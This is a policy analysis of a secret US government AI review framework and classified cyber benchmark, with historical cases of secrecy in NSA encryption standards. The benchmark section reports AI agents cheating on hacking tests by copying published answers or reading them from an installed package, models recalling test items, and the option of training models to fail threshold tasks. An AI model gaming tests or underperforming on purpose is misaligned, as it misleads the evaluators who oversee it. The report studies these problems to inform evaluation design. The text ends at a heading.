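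The White House says that testing is voluntary and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That fairly describes OpenAI's legal position, since no known law required the company to wait, but it is harder to reconcile with other officials' remarks. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire, and the official who spoke to Axios in June said that future models at Mythos's level would need to go through the government.

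OpenAI also had an obvious reason to fear refusing, because it received the request while Fable 5 was still offline. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House". Fear was probably not OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, because it was already working with officials on the release before they acted against Anthropic. It also wanted a say in the framework that officials were still writing.

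The best reply to the critics is that both restrictions came before the framework was finished. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) described the eight weeks spent writing the framework as an informal process that relied on government pressure and on companies' belief that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Officials may have been improvising until they had rules, and a review with a 30-day limit could be more predictable than what Anthropic and OpenAI went through. But the framework did not remove the Commerce Department's export powers, and Lutnick's conditions still apply to Anthropic's future models.

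The two cases support the conclusion that, in the summer of 2026, a developer with a model as capable as Mythos could not count on keeping it on the market if the administration objected. This is a narrower conclusion than the critics draw. A true licensing system would have given developers conditions they could read and a license they could rely on. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and, by one account, received its approval, but had to withdraw the model three days after releasing it.

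Whether the review has been voluntary since August depends on what happens to a company that refuses it. The critics' argument would be much weaker if a developer declined to take part, released a model above the threshold and faced no retaliation, but few companies will want to be the first to try.

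## What secrecy protects and costs in a technical standard

Developers could see how their models measure up if the government made its cyber benchmark public, but the benchmark would probably be a worse test. Models could learn the questions, developers could aim just below the threshold, and the tasks might reveal what the government can attack or defend. These are good reasons to keep parts of the benchmark secret, but they apply much more strongly to the test items than to the threshold. Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the test, and public benchmarks contain a lot of them.

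### How test questions leak into training

Published test questions often end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this undermined one of the best-known programming tests, a set of 500 tasks drawn from open-source projects. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out parts of one task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

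The problem got worse in the fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet gone through the later stages of training, on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same tests with their answers, in one case including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but it lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by only 1.5 points.

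The researchers also found signs that models had learned hidden grading rules. On 9 of 63 tasks in a test of AI agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements that appeared in the grading scripts but not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on one task. Some of these mentions may have been good guesses. In one case the model listed the vocal ranges for a four-part chorale, which are fairly standard in music.

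Hacking tests have the same weakness. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared AI agents on a public collection of old capture-the-flag challenges and on live contests with unpublished challenges. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. The live contests may have been harder, but the agents' logs contain more direct evidence of cheating. When the researchers gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and they counted 71 attempts to cheat, mostly by copying the answer from a public page. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the answer from it. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better at finding published answers.

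Hiding the exact questions is only a partial defense. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can also help a model find the right answer. NSA therefore could not safely publish detailed descriptions of its tasks either. It would also have to stop developers from recording the questions during a test, which is difficult if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

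### Aiming just below the threshold

If the test and threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid government review could train many versions of a model and release the best one that stayed below the threshold. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites research showing that some large providers similarly gamed public leaderboards by testing multiple versions of their models. A developer could also train a model to fail the kinds of tasks in the test, although users might later recover the hidden ability with different prompts or a little more training.

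However, a developer can aim at a threshold only if it can estimate its model's score. If NSA announced that it covers every model scoring above 60% but kept the tasks secret, a company would not know whether its model was at 40% or 80%. Keeping the test items secret would therefore prevent most of this gaming, even if the threshold were public.

A secret threshold can also leak through the government's answers to developers. Under the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. A company with an in-house test whose scores closely track NSA's could use each answer to halve the threshold's possible range, so seven well-chosen questions would narrow a 100-point scale to less than one point. Reviews are surely too slow and test scores too noisy for that, but two or three answers could still give a large developer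 a fair idea of the threshold, which a company asking for the first time would lack.

### What a hacking test can reveal

A realistic hacking test needs realistic targets. If NSA uses software flaws that nobody has patched, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. If it bases tasks on its own operations, publishing them could expose its methods. Even the choice of targets might show foreign governments which American systems U.S. officials consider weak. These risks are the best argument for classifying the benchmark rather than merely withholding its questions, which a private company can do without the classification system.

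Nobody outside the government knows whether the benchmark contains such material. Its tasks could be mostly ordinary exercises, like those in public tests. The order requires the process to be classified but does not explain why.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for overall scores. NIST's testing center has published hacking scores for both American and Chinese models, including the number of steps models completed in a simulated attack on a company network. Results for individual tasks could be more sensitive, because criminals could use a list of the systems each model can break into to choose which model to use or steal.

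| Part of the benchmark | Would publishing it help models learn the answers? | Would it help developers aim below the threshold? | Would it reveal government capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items and solutions | Yes, directly | Yes, because developers could score their own models | Yes, if the tasks use real flaws or methods |
| Scores | Hardly, unless they come with detailed feedback | Somewhat, by letting developers calibrate their own tests | Hardly for overall scores, more for single tasks |
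| Threshold | No | Only with a way to estimate a model's score | Only if it describes an attack the government cannot stop |

Developers need the threshold more than any other part of the standard for planning, and the case for keeping it secret is the weakest. A threshold stated as a number would reveal little about NSA's methods. One stated in words, such as "can take over a fully patched network of this type", would be more useful to developers, but an adversary might learn something from it about American defenses.

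### Mistakes that outsiders find

Contamination makes models look more capable than they are. Faulty tasks usually do the opposite, because they mark correct work as wrong.

OpenAI reexamined 138 of the 500 programming tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Many of the automatic checks required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI then recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but had to withdraw that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks are broken.

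Other benchmarks have faults too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks overall and in 42.2% of those about safety and alignment. The agent also raises false alarms. When its findings were compared with repairs that one benchmark's maintainers had made independently, only 58% strictly matched, though the maintainers had probably missed some faults. Even if the true share of broken tasks is well below a quarter, it could still be large enough to matter.

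Smaller audits by people also found faults in benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures were wrong, because the grader had rejected acceptable work or the task could not be completed. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) traced a third of the errors recorded in a test of data-processing agents to the test itself. Hacking tests are particularly prone to faults because they need working practice systems. Lee and colleagues had to repair or discard 26 of the roughly 200 challenges they took from the public collection, often because files were missing.

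In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. Suppose NSA sets the threshold at 60%, but a quarter of its tasks are faulty and impossible to complete. A model that solves 70% of the sound tasks would score 52.5% and would not be reviewed. It would have to solve 80% of them to be covered.

NSA could reduce this problem by first running a known model, such as Mythos Preview, and setting the threshold at that model's score. Impossible tasks would then lower the threshold and the tested model's score equally, but some faults affect some models more than others. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from their benchmarks, the ranking of the models changed.

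NSA can look for such faults in secret, since it employs expert hackers and could run an AI auditor on a classified network. Privately written tasks may also be better from the start, because many public ones were adapted from old software repairs that weren't designed as tests. OpenAI now favors purpose-built tests for that reason.

Still, the people who built the tests checked them and missed most of the faults described here, which others found later. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts who write tasks take a lot of context for granted and do not notice when their instructions leave it out. Developers are good at catching these omissions because they can see exactly what their model did and why the grader rejected it. They may not be able to do this with the classified benchmark. Breaking Defense noted that the government may not even tell them the result.

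### Public and classified standards compared

NIST normally develops its guidance through public drafts and comments. A classified standard differs from that process at every stage.

| Stage | Public standard | Classified standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agency posts drafts and usually explains its choices | Officials with clearances write it, along with any outsiders they invite |
| Outside comment | Anyone can object, including competitors and foreign experts | Only people with a clearance and a need to know can object |
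| Reproducing results | Other laboratories can repeat the test | Only agencies with access can repeat it |
| Correcting errors | Anyone can report a fault, and users can see the correction | The agency has to find the fault or hear of it from someone with access |
| Revision | Each new version has a date, and users can compare it with the last | The agency can change the test without telling anyone |
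| Adoption by others | Anyone can copy the text into a contract or law | Others can at most refer to the agency's decisions |

Openness does not guarantee good science. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a review of AI hacking systems which found that most publications report little beyond the number of successes, and that their tests differ too much to compare. A careful secret test could be more reliable than a careless public one, but outsiders can tell when a public test is careless.

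Public comment is most valuable when it attracts people who want to prove a standard's authors wrong. NIST chooses new encryption methods by inviting researchers to attack the candidates for years before it adopts any. One candidate for digital signatures, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review when Anthropic researchers found an improved attack on it with Claude Mythos Preview. NIST learned of the problem before anyone depended on HAWK. NSA has its own experts, but it cannot recruit every critic or know in advance which one will find a flaw.

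Secrecy makes adoption difficult even for organizations that trust NSA. A bank that buys an AI service can require the supplier to report the service's score on a public test and can hire someone to check it, but it cannot write a classified score into the contract. The bank could ask whether NSA has designated the model as covered, but that only works if the supplier knows the answer and is allowed to share it.

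An insurer pricing the risk that customers will misuse a model also wants to know how capable the model is, but it could learn from a designation only that the model was above an unknown threshold on the date of the test. If a state legislature borrowed the term "covered frontier model" for its own law, the law's reach would change whenever NSA changed its threshold, and neither companies nor state officials could tell that it had changed.

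Other countries would have to decide whether to rely on a test that most of them cannot examine. The United States could share it with close allies through intelligence channels, as it does with other secrets, but those allies could not show it to their own companies or defend it in a public debate. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that the system's opacity undermines trust in the United States and abroad. This is still a prediction, because no country has publicly refused to accept the benchmark.

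### Four secrets in encryption standards

NSA has often helped NIST write standards for civilian encryption and has sometimes kept part of the work secret. In four well-known cases, the public eventually learned most of the truth.

The first was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, adopted in 1977. IBM had designed the cipher with advice from NSA. The method was public, but the designers would not explain how they had chosen its eight "S-boxes", tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected NSA had planted a weakness in the tables. They also thought the 56-bit key was short enough for NSA to try every possible key.

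The critics were wrong about the tables. In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that tracks how small differences between messages affect the encrypted results. The S-boxes resisted it remarkably well. In 1994, 17 years after DES was published, Don Coppersmith, one of its IBM designers, explained that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. They kept quiet after discussions with NSA because the technique would work against many other ciphers. The criticism of the key, however, was justified. NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64, and they had compromised. No one publicly broke a key until 1997, when volunteers pooled thousands of computers to try one possibility after another. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a single machine for less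 than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

NSA kept the whole Skipjack cipher secret. NIST adopted it in 1994 in a standard, FIPS 185, for use in devices such as the Clipper telephone chip. The government would hold copies of each chip's keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. NSA classified the cipher partly to prevent anyone from building compatible devices whose keys the government did not hold. Critics suspected that the cipher contained a hidden weakness. The government allowed five outside cryptographers to examine it in 1993, and they reported no sign of one, but others could not check their work.

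In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, exposed the Clipper chip's most important flaw, which let users defeat its eavesdropping feature without knowing anything about its classified cipher, Skipjack. Each device sent a block of data that identified its key to investigators, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the block, so a user could forge a valid-looking one by trying about 65,000 possibilities. NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, four years after NIST had adopted it. By then the Clipper program had failed, mainly because few people wanted a telephone to which the government held the keys. Soon after the declassification, researchers broke a version of Skipjack with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. That left a thin margin of safety, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

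The worst suspicion proved right in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that NSA developed and NIST standardized in 2006. The method was public and used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, but NSA did not explain where the points came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a way to predict the output. At each step, the generator used its secret internal state *s* to calculate two points. It published most of *sQ* as random output and used *sP* to produce its next state. Anyone who had chosen the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and had kept the number *d*, could multiply the output point by *d* to get *sP* and predict everything the generator produced from then on.

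The researchers could show that such a backdoor was possible, but not that NSA had the number. Stronger evidence came in 2013, when news organizations reported on documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. NIST advised against using the generator that September and withdrew it in 2014, eight years after publishing it. Cook (2026) states as fact in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that NSA inserted a backdoor. Most cryptographers agree, although NSA has never released the number that would settle the matter.

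NIST's own elliptic curves, published in 2000, looked suspicious for a similar reason. Each curve came from a "seed", a number that the designers ran through a hash function to produce part of the curve's equation. NSA supplied the seeds without explanation (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Critics worried that the agency had tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only NSA knew.

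For years nobody could disprove this. According to the best available story, the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas hashed a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the exact words. The correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* shows that when the security engineer Steve Weis asked NIST for its records in 2019, the agency replied that it had none.

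Weis was later part of the Anthropic team that solved the puzzle in October 2026. An internal Claude model solved it in less than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model found that some seeds had zeros where an old random number generator in the C programming language would leave them. It then ran the generator backward and recovered its starting values, which were the date and time. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, came from a run that began on August 16, 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda rebuilt the procedure and confirmed the result.

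This makes deliberate sabotage very unlikely. The best-known theory of how NSA could have rigged a curve required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, roughly 10^21 options. Valsorda calculated that even picking the most convenient second in 1997 or 1998 would have given NSA barely 30 bits, about a billion options. A few details remain unexplained, including why NSA published only about half of the valid seeds the procedure produced. The discovery also does not rule out weaknesses that nobody planted. Less than two months later, Valsorda concluded from new NSA guidance that curves of this size were probably much weaker than people had thought.

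The explanation came 26 years after NIST published the curves. Robinson (2026) observed in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that the doubt had gradually weakened trust in the meantime. Valsorda had offered the reward partly because the speculation was damaging confidence in systems he considered sound.

### How far the cases apply to an AI test

These cases don't provide a simple rule for whether to trust NSA. Dual_EC and the curves both depended on unexplained numbers from the agency, and outsiders could not have told from the secrecy alone that only Dual_EC had a backdoor. Anyone who always trusted NSA would have used that compromised generator, but assuming the worst every time would have been wrong about the S-boxes, Skipjack and the curves.

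DES is the best precedent for keeping a test secret. Its designers kept a real technique for breaking ciphers secret for about 16 years. NSA could have equally good reasons for hiding how its hacking tasks work. But DES also shows that an agency can be right about one part of a standard and still push for a weak choice in another.

The cyber benchmark most resembles Skipjack, because outsiders cannot examine the tasks. In the other three cases, researchers could study the published method, which is how they found the flaw in Dual_EC within about a year. Blaze's discovery suggests that outsiders can also find problems around a secret component if they can see how the rest of the system works. In the benchmark's case, they might notice that agencies were testing the wrong version of a model or leaving its safeguards switched on, but they have little opportunity to do so while the review framework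 is also unpublished.

In other ways an AI test is different from a cipher. Cryptographers have long held that a good cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An AI test is more like an exam, which stops working once students have the questions. The usual argument for openness in cryptography therefore does not apply to the test items, but it does apply to the scoring rules and the reasoning behind the threshold.

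The possible abuses differ too. A hidden flaw in a cipher lets someone read other people's messages, whereas a flaw in the benchmark would put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, letting a dangerous model escape review or delaying a harmless one. Critics are more likely to suspect favoritism than a backdoor, for example a threshold that catches one company's model but not a competitor's. Nobody has presented evidence of this, but NSA can't easily disprove it while the threshold is secret.

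The largest difference is that AI tests go out of date much faster than encryption standards. DES remained in use for more than two decades, so an explanation after 17 years still concerned a standard in use. OpenAI reported that the best models went from solving 23.3% of the public tasks on SWE-Bench Pro to 80.3% in eight months, and it stopped recommending the test soon afterward. Even four years of secrecy, as with Skipjack, would outlast several generations of models, so an apology in 2030 would not help a developer whose model NSA had wrongly designated.

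Fast change also makes it easier to publish some tasks later, because NSA will have to replace its tasks regularly as models improve, and old tasks lose most of their value. NSA could not publish tasks that expose flaws still present in real systems.

As a precaution, NSA could keep good records now without weakening security. The curves remained under suspicion for so long because NIST had no documents and the people involved remembered the story wrongly. A classified note from 1997 explaining that the seeds came from the computer's clock would have let NSA end the argument whenever it chose. If officials now write down how they selected the tasks and why they chose the threshold, someone will at least be able to check their reasons later.

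## How companies obtain and follow criteria that are not public

To read the classified threshold, a company needs a facility clearance, cleared employees and NSA's agreement that they need to know it. For contractors, a Top Secret clearance now takes more than seven months on average, while leading developers release new models every few months.

### Sponsorship and foreign ownership

A company cannot start the facility clearance process itself, because under the federal rule quoted in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a contractor "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination." A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that the company needs classified information for a particular purpose. Developers that sell models to defense or intelligence agencies can ask those agencies to sponsor them. A startup without such a contract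 has no obvious sponsor, and Executive Order 14409 leaves open whether taking part in a voluntary review would count as a need for access to classified information.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes most of these requests. It handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and was returning 67% of them as incomplete in December 2025, according to Jones. The company's senior executive and its security officer must obtain clearances too. DCSA does not publish a processing time.

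DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control and influence. Companies must disclose foreign investors with 5% or more of their shares, foreign directors and large foreign sources of income. A company is ineligible if foreign dominance over its management might harm its classified work, according to *Companies in Mitigation Process*. Otherwise it can usually negotiate a remedy. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* lists remedies ranging from a board resolution to a proxy agreement. A resolution may be enough if a foreign investor has a small stake and no board seat. Under a proxy agreement, foreign owners give their voting rights to cleared American citizens. These negotiations add to the wait. They could easily affect AI developers, because several have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds.

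### Clearing people, rooms and networks

Clearing a person takes two main steps. Investigators check the person's background, and adjudicators then decide whether to grant access. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published average times for both steps in 2026. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the vetting system, gives shorter times for investigations in *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* and for the whole process in *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*. Its times are shorter partly because it leaves out the slowest 10% of cases.

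| Average time in days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation (ClearanceJobs) | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication (ClearanceJobs) | 117 | 126 |
| Investigation, fastest 90% of cases (the council) | 44 | 57 |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases (the council) | 92 | 205 |

The two steps together take 176 days for Secret and 223 for Top Secret, according to the ClearanceJobs figures. Older official figures are less reliable. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, mostly because officials had used the wrong calculation method. The officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward.

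Hiring people who already have clearances is faster, but it does not replace the facility clearance.

To keep classified material, the company also needs approved rooms and computers with no connection to its ordinary network. It can avoid this expense with a clearance for access only, which lets employees read the material at a government site. But they could not take notes back to the office, so comparing the threshold with the company's own test results would be awkward.

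### Briefings and unclassified summaries

Agencies sometimes brief people who have no clearance. In February 2018, federal officials gave state election officials "one-day read-ins" on classified information about threats to voting systems. The Department of Homeland Security also sponsors clearances for selected people in critical infrastructure whose employers have no classified contract. Information technology is a critical infrastructure sector, so AI developers might qualify.

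NSA could tell a developer's chief executive the threshold in a briefing, but the executive would have to remember it and keep it from most colleagues. NSA would also have to repeat the briefing whenever it changed the test.

An unclassified summary would reach more of the people who need it. Intelligence agencies often write reports with a "tearline" and put a version they can share more widely below it. NSA could similarly tell a developer that its model was covered because of its ability to attack company networks, without describing the tasks or giving the score. At a minimum, it could say only whether the model was covered, though it is not publicly known whether NSA classifies even that answer. Tech Policy Press presumed that participating companies would learn their models' scores, but warned that employees without clearances might not.

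The government's reply to Protect Democracy's records request included an index of withheld documents. According to Bot Mutiny, the index lists the framework, a draft order and 28 other records from June 25 to September 17, 2026. Those 28 records are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, that told AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials cited the exemption for classified information for these records too, but perhaps only for some passages, as with the framework. If whole messages were classified, only cleared employees could have read them, on approved systems.

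### Keeping the threshold secret inside a laboratory

Suppose three employees of an AI developer learn a classified threshold. Most of the engineers who train the model, test it and build its safeguards have no security clearance, and many are foreign nationals, who with rare exceptions cannot get one. The three employees cannot tell these colleagues the threshold, even in private. They cannot paraphrase it either, because a paraphrase of classified information is also classified.

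They can still discuss public information and the company's own test results. They can also give instructions, such as "finish the hacking tests by March 1" or "do not announce a launch date yet," without giving the reason. Before putting anything more specific in writing, they should ask NSA to approve unclassified wording.

Engineers can also infer secret criteria from the instructions they receive. If cleared staff let a model that scores 58 on an in-house test proceed but send one that scores 61 for review, engineers can guess that the threshold corresponds to a score of about 60. The cleared staff could hide the threshold better by sending every model that scores above 40 for review, but the company would then request many unnecessary reviews.

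Engineers also do worse work when they don't know the purpose of an instruction. If they knew that NSA was worried about attacks on company networks, they could concentrate their safeguards there. Without that knowledge, they also can't point out that a cleared colleague has misunderstood the test. A developer that can get security clearances for only a few people should therefore include an engineer who runs its hacking evaluations, not just lawyers and government-relations staff.

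Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the framework's reported limits on employee access as applying to the developer's own staff. If that is correct, engineers might be unable to investigate a problem that government testers found during the review.

### Nuclear plants and the design basis threat

Nuclear power plant operators have long had to meet a security standard that is only partly public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires them to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to stop. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its reactor security rules, so some details may have changed since.

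The public regulation describes the attack in general terms. The attackers are well trained and willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. They may also use vehicle bombs or hack the plant's computers. The NRC withholds the numbers, such as how many attackers and how large a bomb a plant must expect.

Plant operators learn these details from documents that the NRC protects as Safeguards Information. This material is sensitive but unclassified, so employees who need it for their work and pass a background check can read it without a security clearance. The guards can therefore know how large an attack to expect.

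Each operator writes a security plan for the NRC to approve. At least once every three years, the NRC tests the plant with a mock assault. Trained attackers carrying laser gear instead of live weapons try to reach and "destroy" the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. If the guards fail, the operator must promptly correct the weakness or add temporary protection. The NRC publishes overall results but withholds details that could help real attackers.

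In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to run the mock attack force for these tests, although Wackenhut also supplied guards at nearly half of the plants. Congress's auditors raised a more basic concern in 2006, after the NRC's staff had shown the industry a draft of the threat and removed some weapons from it when the industry objected. The auditors concluded that this made it appear that staff had based the changes on what companies wanted to defend against, not on what terrorists might do. Outsiders could not judge the changes because the details were secret. Critics could raise the same concern about the AI review framework, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft.

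Operators can appeal inspection findings, ask for exemptions and challenge NRC orders. Outsiders can comment on the public part of the regulation and challenge it in court. New York State, the watchdog group Public Citizen and a citizens' group from San Luis Obispo, California, challenged the current version after the NRC issued it in 2007, objecting that it did not require plants to defend against attacks by aircraft. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the rule. It accepted the NRC's reasoning that stopping hostile aircraft was mainly the job of the military and aviation authorities, and that plants had other ways to limit the damage.

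The challengers lost, but they could bring the case because the public text showed which kinds of attack the NRC had left out. They could not have argued in the same way about the number of attackers. Publishing just the types of attack that the AI benchmark covers would let outside experts point out a missing one.

### Transport security directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue security directives to airlines, airports, railroads and pipeline operators without first asking for public comment if it decides the matter is urgent. It often withholds them from the public as Sensitive Security Information, another protected but unclassified category. An airline receives the text directly and may show it to employees who need it to do their jobs.

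The regulation for airlines requires an airline that receives a directive to confirm receipt and tell TSA how it will carry out the measures. If it cannot carry them out, it must propose alternatives for TSA to approve. It may also send comments, but these do not delay the deadline. TSA inspectors check compliance, and the agency can impose fines. An operator that believes a directive is unlawful usually has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

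TSA's pipeline directives are a useful precedent for AI because they began as a response to hacking. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, TSA issued two directives. It did not publish the second, from that July, which contained detailed technical requirements. Pipeline companies complained that some of these requirements did not suit the computers that control their equipment. A year later TSA published a replacement that named the security results it wanted and let each company propose how to achieve them. This version was safer to publish because a goal such as separating control systems from office networks reveals less to attackers than a list of exact settings.

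NRC and TSA let the organizations that must meet a requirement read it. They can do this partly because they know which organizations they regulate and partly because they put the requirements in unclassified categories, which do not exclude employees without security clearances. AI developers need no license, so NSA has no equivalent list of companies. NSA also could not show the threshold to uncleared engineers unless someone declassified it.

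### Who has seen the review framework

Companies can see the review framework more easily than the threshold, but the White House has shown it selectively. On the morning of August 4, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen its details, people familiar with the plans told Semafor. The companies that had commented on a draft had probably not seen the final text. The companies that officials briefed later that day agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan.

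It is unclear how many smaller developers attended the briefing. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room, while Forlini heard that "a variety of smaller companies" had attended. A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. These accounts are compatible if a few smaller companies attended and most did not, but none of the reports names any smaller company that attended.

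Axios reported that the administration planned to give the details only to companies that take part, so a developer that missed the briefing may have to express interest before it can read the terms. Some companies may stay out for that reason, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. A developer could ask for the text under a nondisclosure agreement, but nobody has publicly reported whether that works.

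Large developers have since also gone through the process. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Business customers know much less. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit, describes the consequences for Legion, a small company that Rothrock runs and that makes AI software for lawyers. Legion was using Fable 5 to write code when it lost access in June. It sued the government over the shutdown and dropped the case when access returned. Rothrock now has to decide whether to take engineers off product work to build backups with other models. Whether that would be prudent or a waste depends on rules that Legion cannot read. Legion's other developers are in Canada, so Rothrock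 also wants to know whether the framework restricts foreign nationals, as the June order did.

Rothrock complains that Legion has no way to apply for early access. The government said it withheld the emails because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Developers probably supplied those lists, so a business that wants early access should start by asking its AI supplier.

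It is also unknown whether the European Union or other American allies have seen the framework. The administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed that decision, according to an October 11 Telegraph report relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain can again test American models early, but the report did not indicate whether British officials had read the framework.

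### Whether secrecy favors the largest developers

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups told Trump that sharing a framework with only the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulators. Stan (2026) reported the same concern in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The groups accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some passages.

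In *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), Chavez, a co-founder of the startup studio super{set}, gave an investor's version of the argument in the same lawsuit. He wrote that young companies have no government-relations departments and cannot compete for a place on a list whose criteria they cannot see. He sees strict rules as less of a problem if they are public. Privacy laws imposed heavy duties on his earlier companies, but entrepreneurs could read the laws and even build businesses that helped others comply.

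The reported exemption for open models weakens this argument, because it means that most of the companies that know the rules are also the ones that face a review. Nolan noted that the exemption could help companies catch up with the leaders by sparing them regulatory obstacles. Chinese developers benefit too. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which does not matter to China.

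An exemption known only from news reports is hard for an open-model developer to rely on, because the developer cannot check its wording or show it to an investor. Nolan found that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could voluntarily submit those models. Some people fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved."

Secrecy probably harms small developers of closed models most if they are about to reach the frontier. Such a developer's next model may be covered, but the developer may have no copy of the framework, no cleared staff and no agency willing to sponsor it. A large competitor may already have all three. A developer of open models may well benefit more from the exemption than from a copy of the rules. Customers that are trusted partners gain an advantage over competitors that have to wait for the public release.

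The size of these effects is unknown. Rothrock and Chavez describe difficult decisions, but neither quantifies the effects of secrecy, and both wrote in support of a lawsuit to end it. Publishing the framework would help smaller developers understand the terms of a review, but it would not reveal the threshold, so companies with cleared staff could still have an advantage.

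## Planning a model release when the threshold is unknown

A developer that does not know the threshold can still estimate how likely its model is to exceed it and prepare for both outcomes. The steps below are for a company with a closed model near the frontier, because the review framework reportedly excludes open models.

1. Sort the company's duties by how binding they are.
2. Choose proxy tests, public or in-house evaluations that can stand in for the classified benchmark.
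3. Estimate the chance that the model is covered.
4. Decide whether and when to ask the government.
5. Fit a review of up to 30 days into the schedule.
6. Prepare a fallback release.
7. Keep dated records.

### Which duties come first

Statutes, regulations and government orders go on the calendar first, because the company must comply with them. Contract terms come next, along with promises to a particular agency, such as those Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June. The company's published commitments come third. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before OpenAI's own staff could use the model. The government's review and NIST's guidance, which serves as a baseline for testing, come last because neither binds a developer on its own.

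The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become de facto standards of care once many companies join, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. A developer that declines a review should be ready to explain why. A developer that takes part still has all its other duties, because nothing in Executive Order 14409 lets a review replace them.

### Choosing proxy tests

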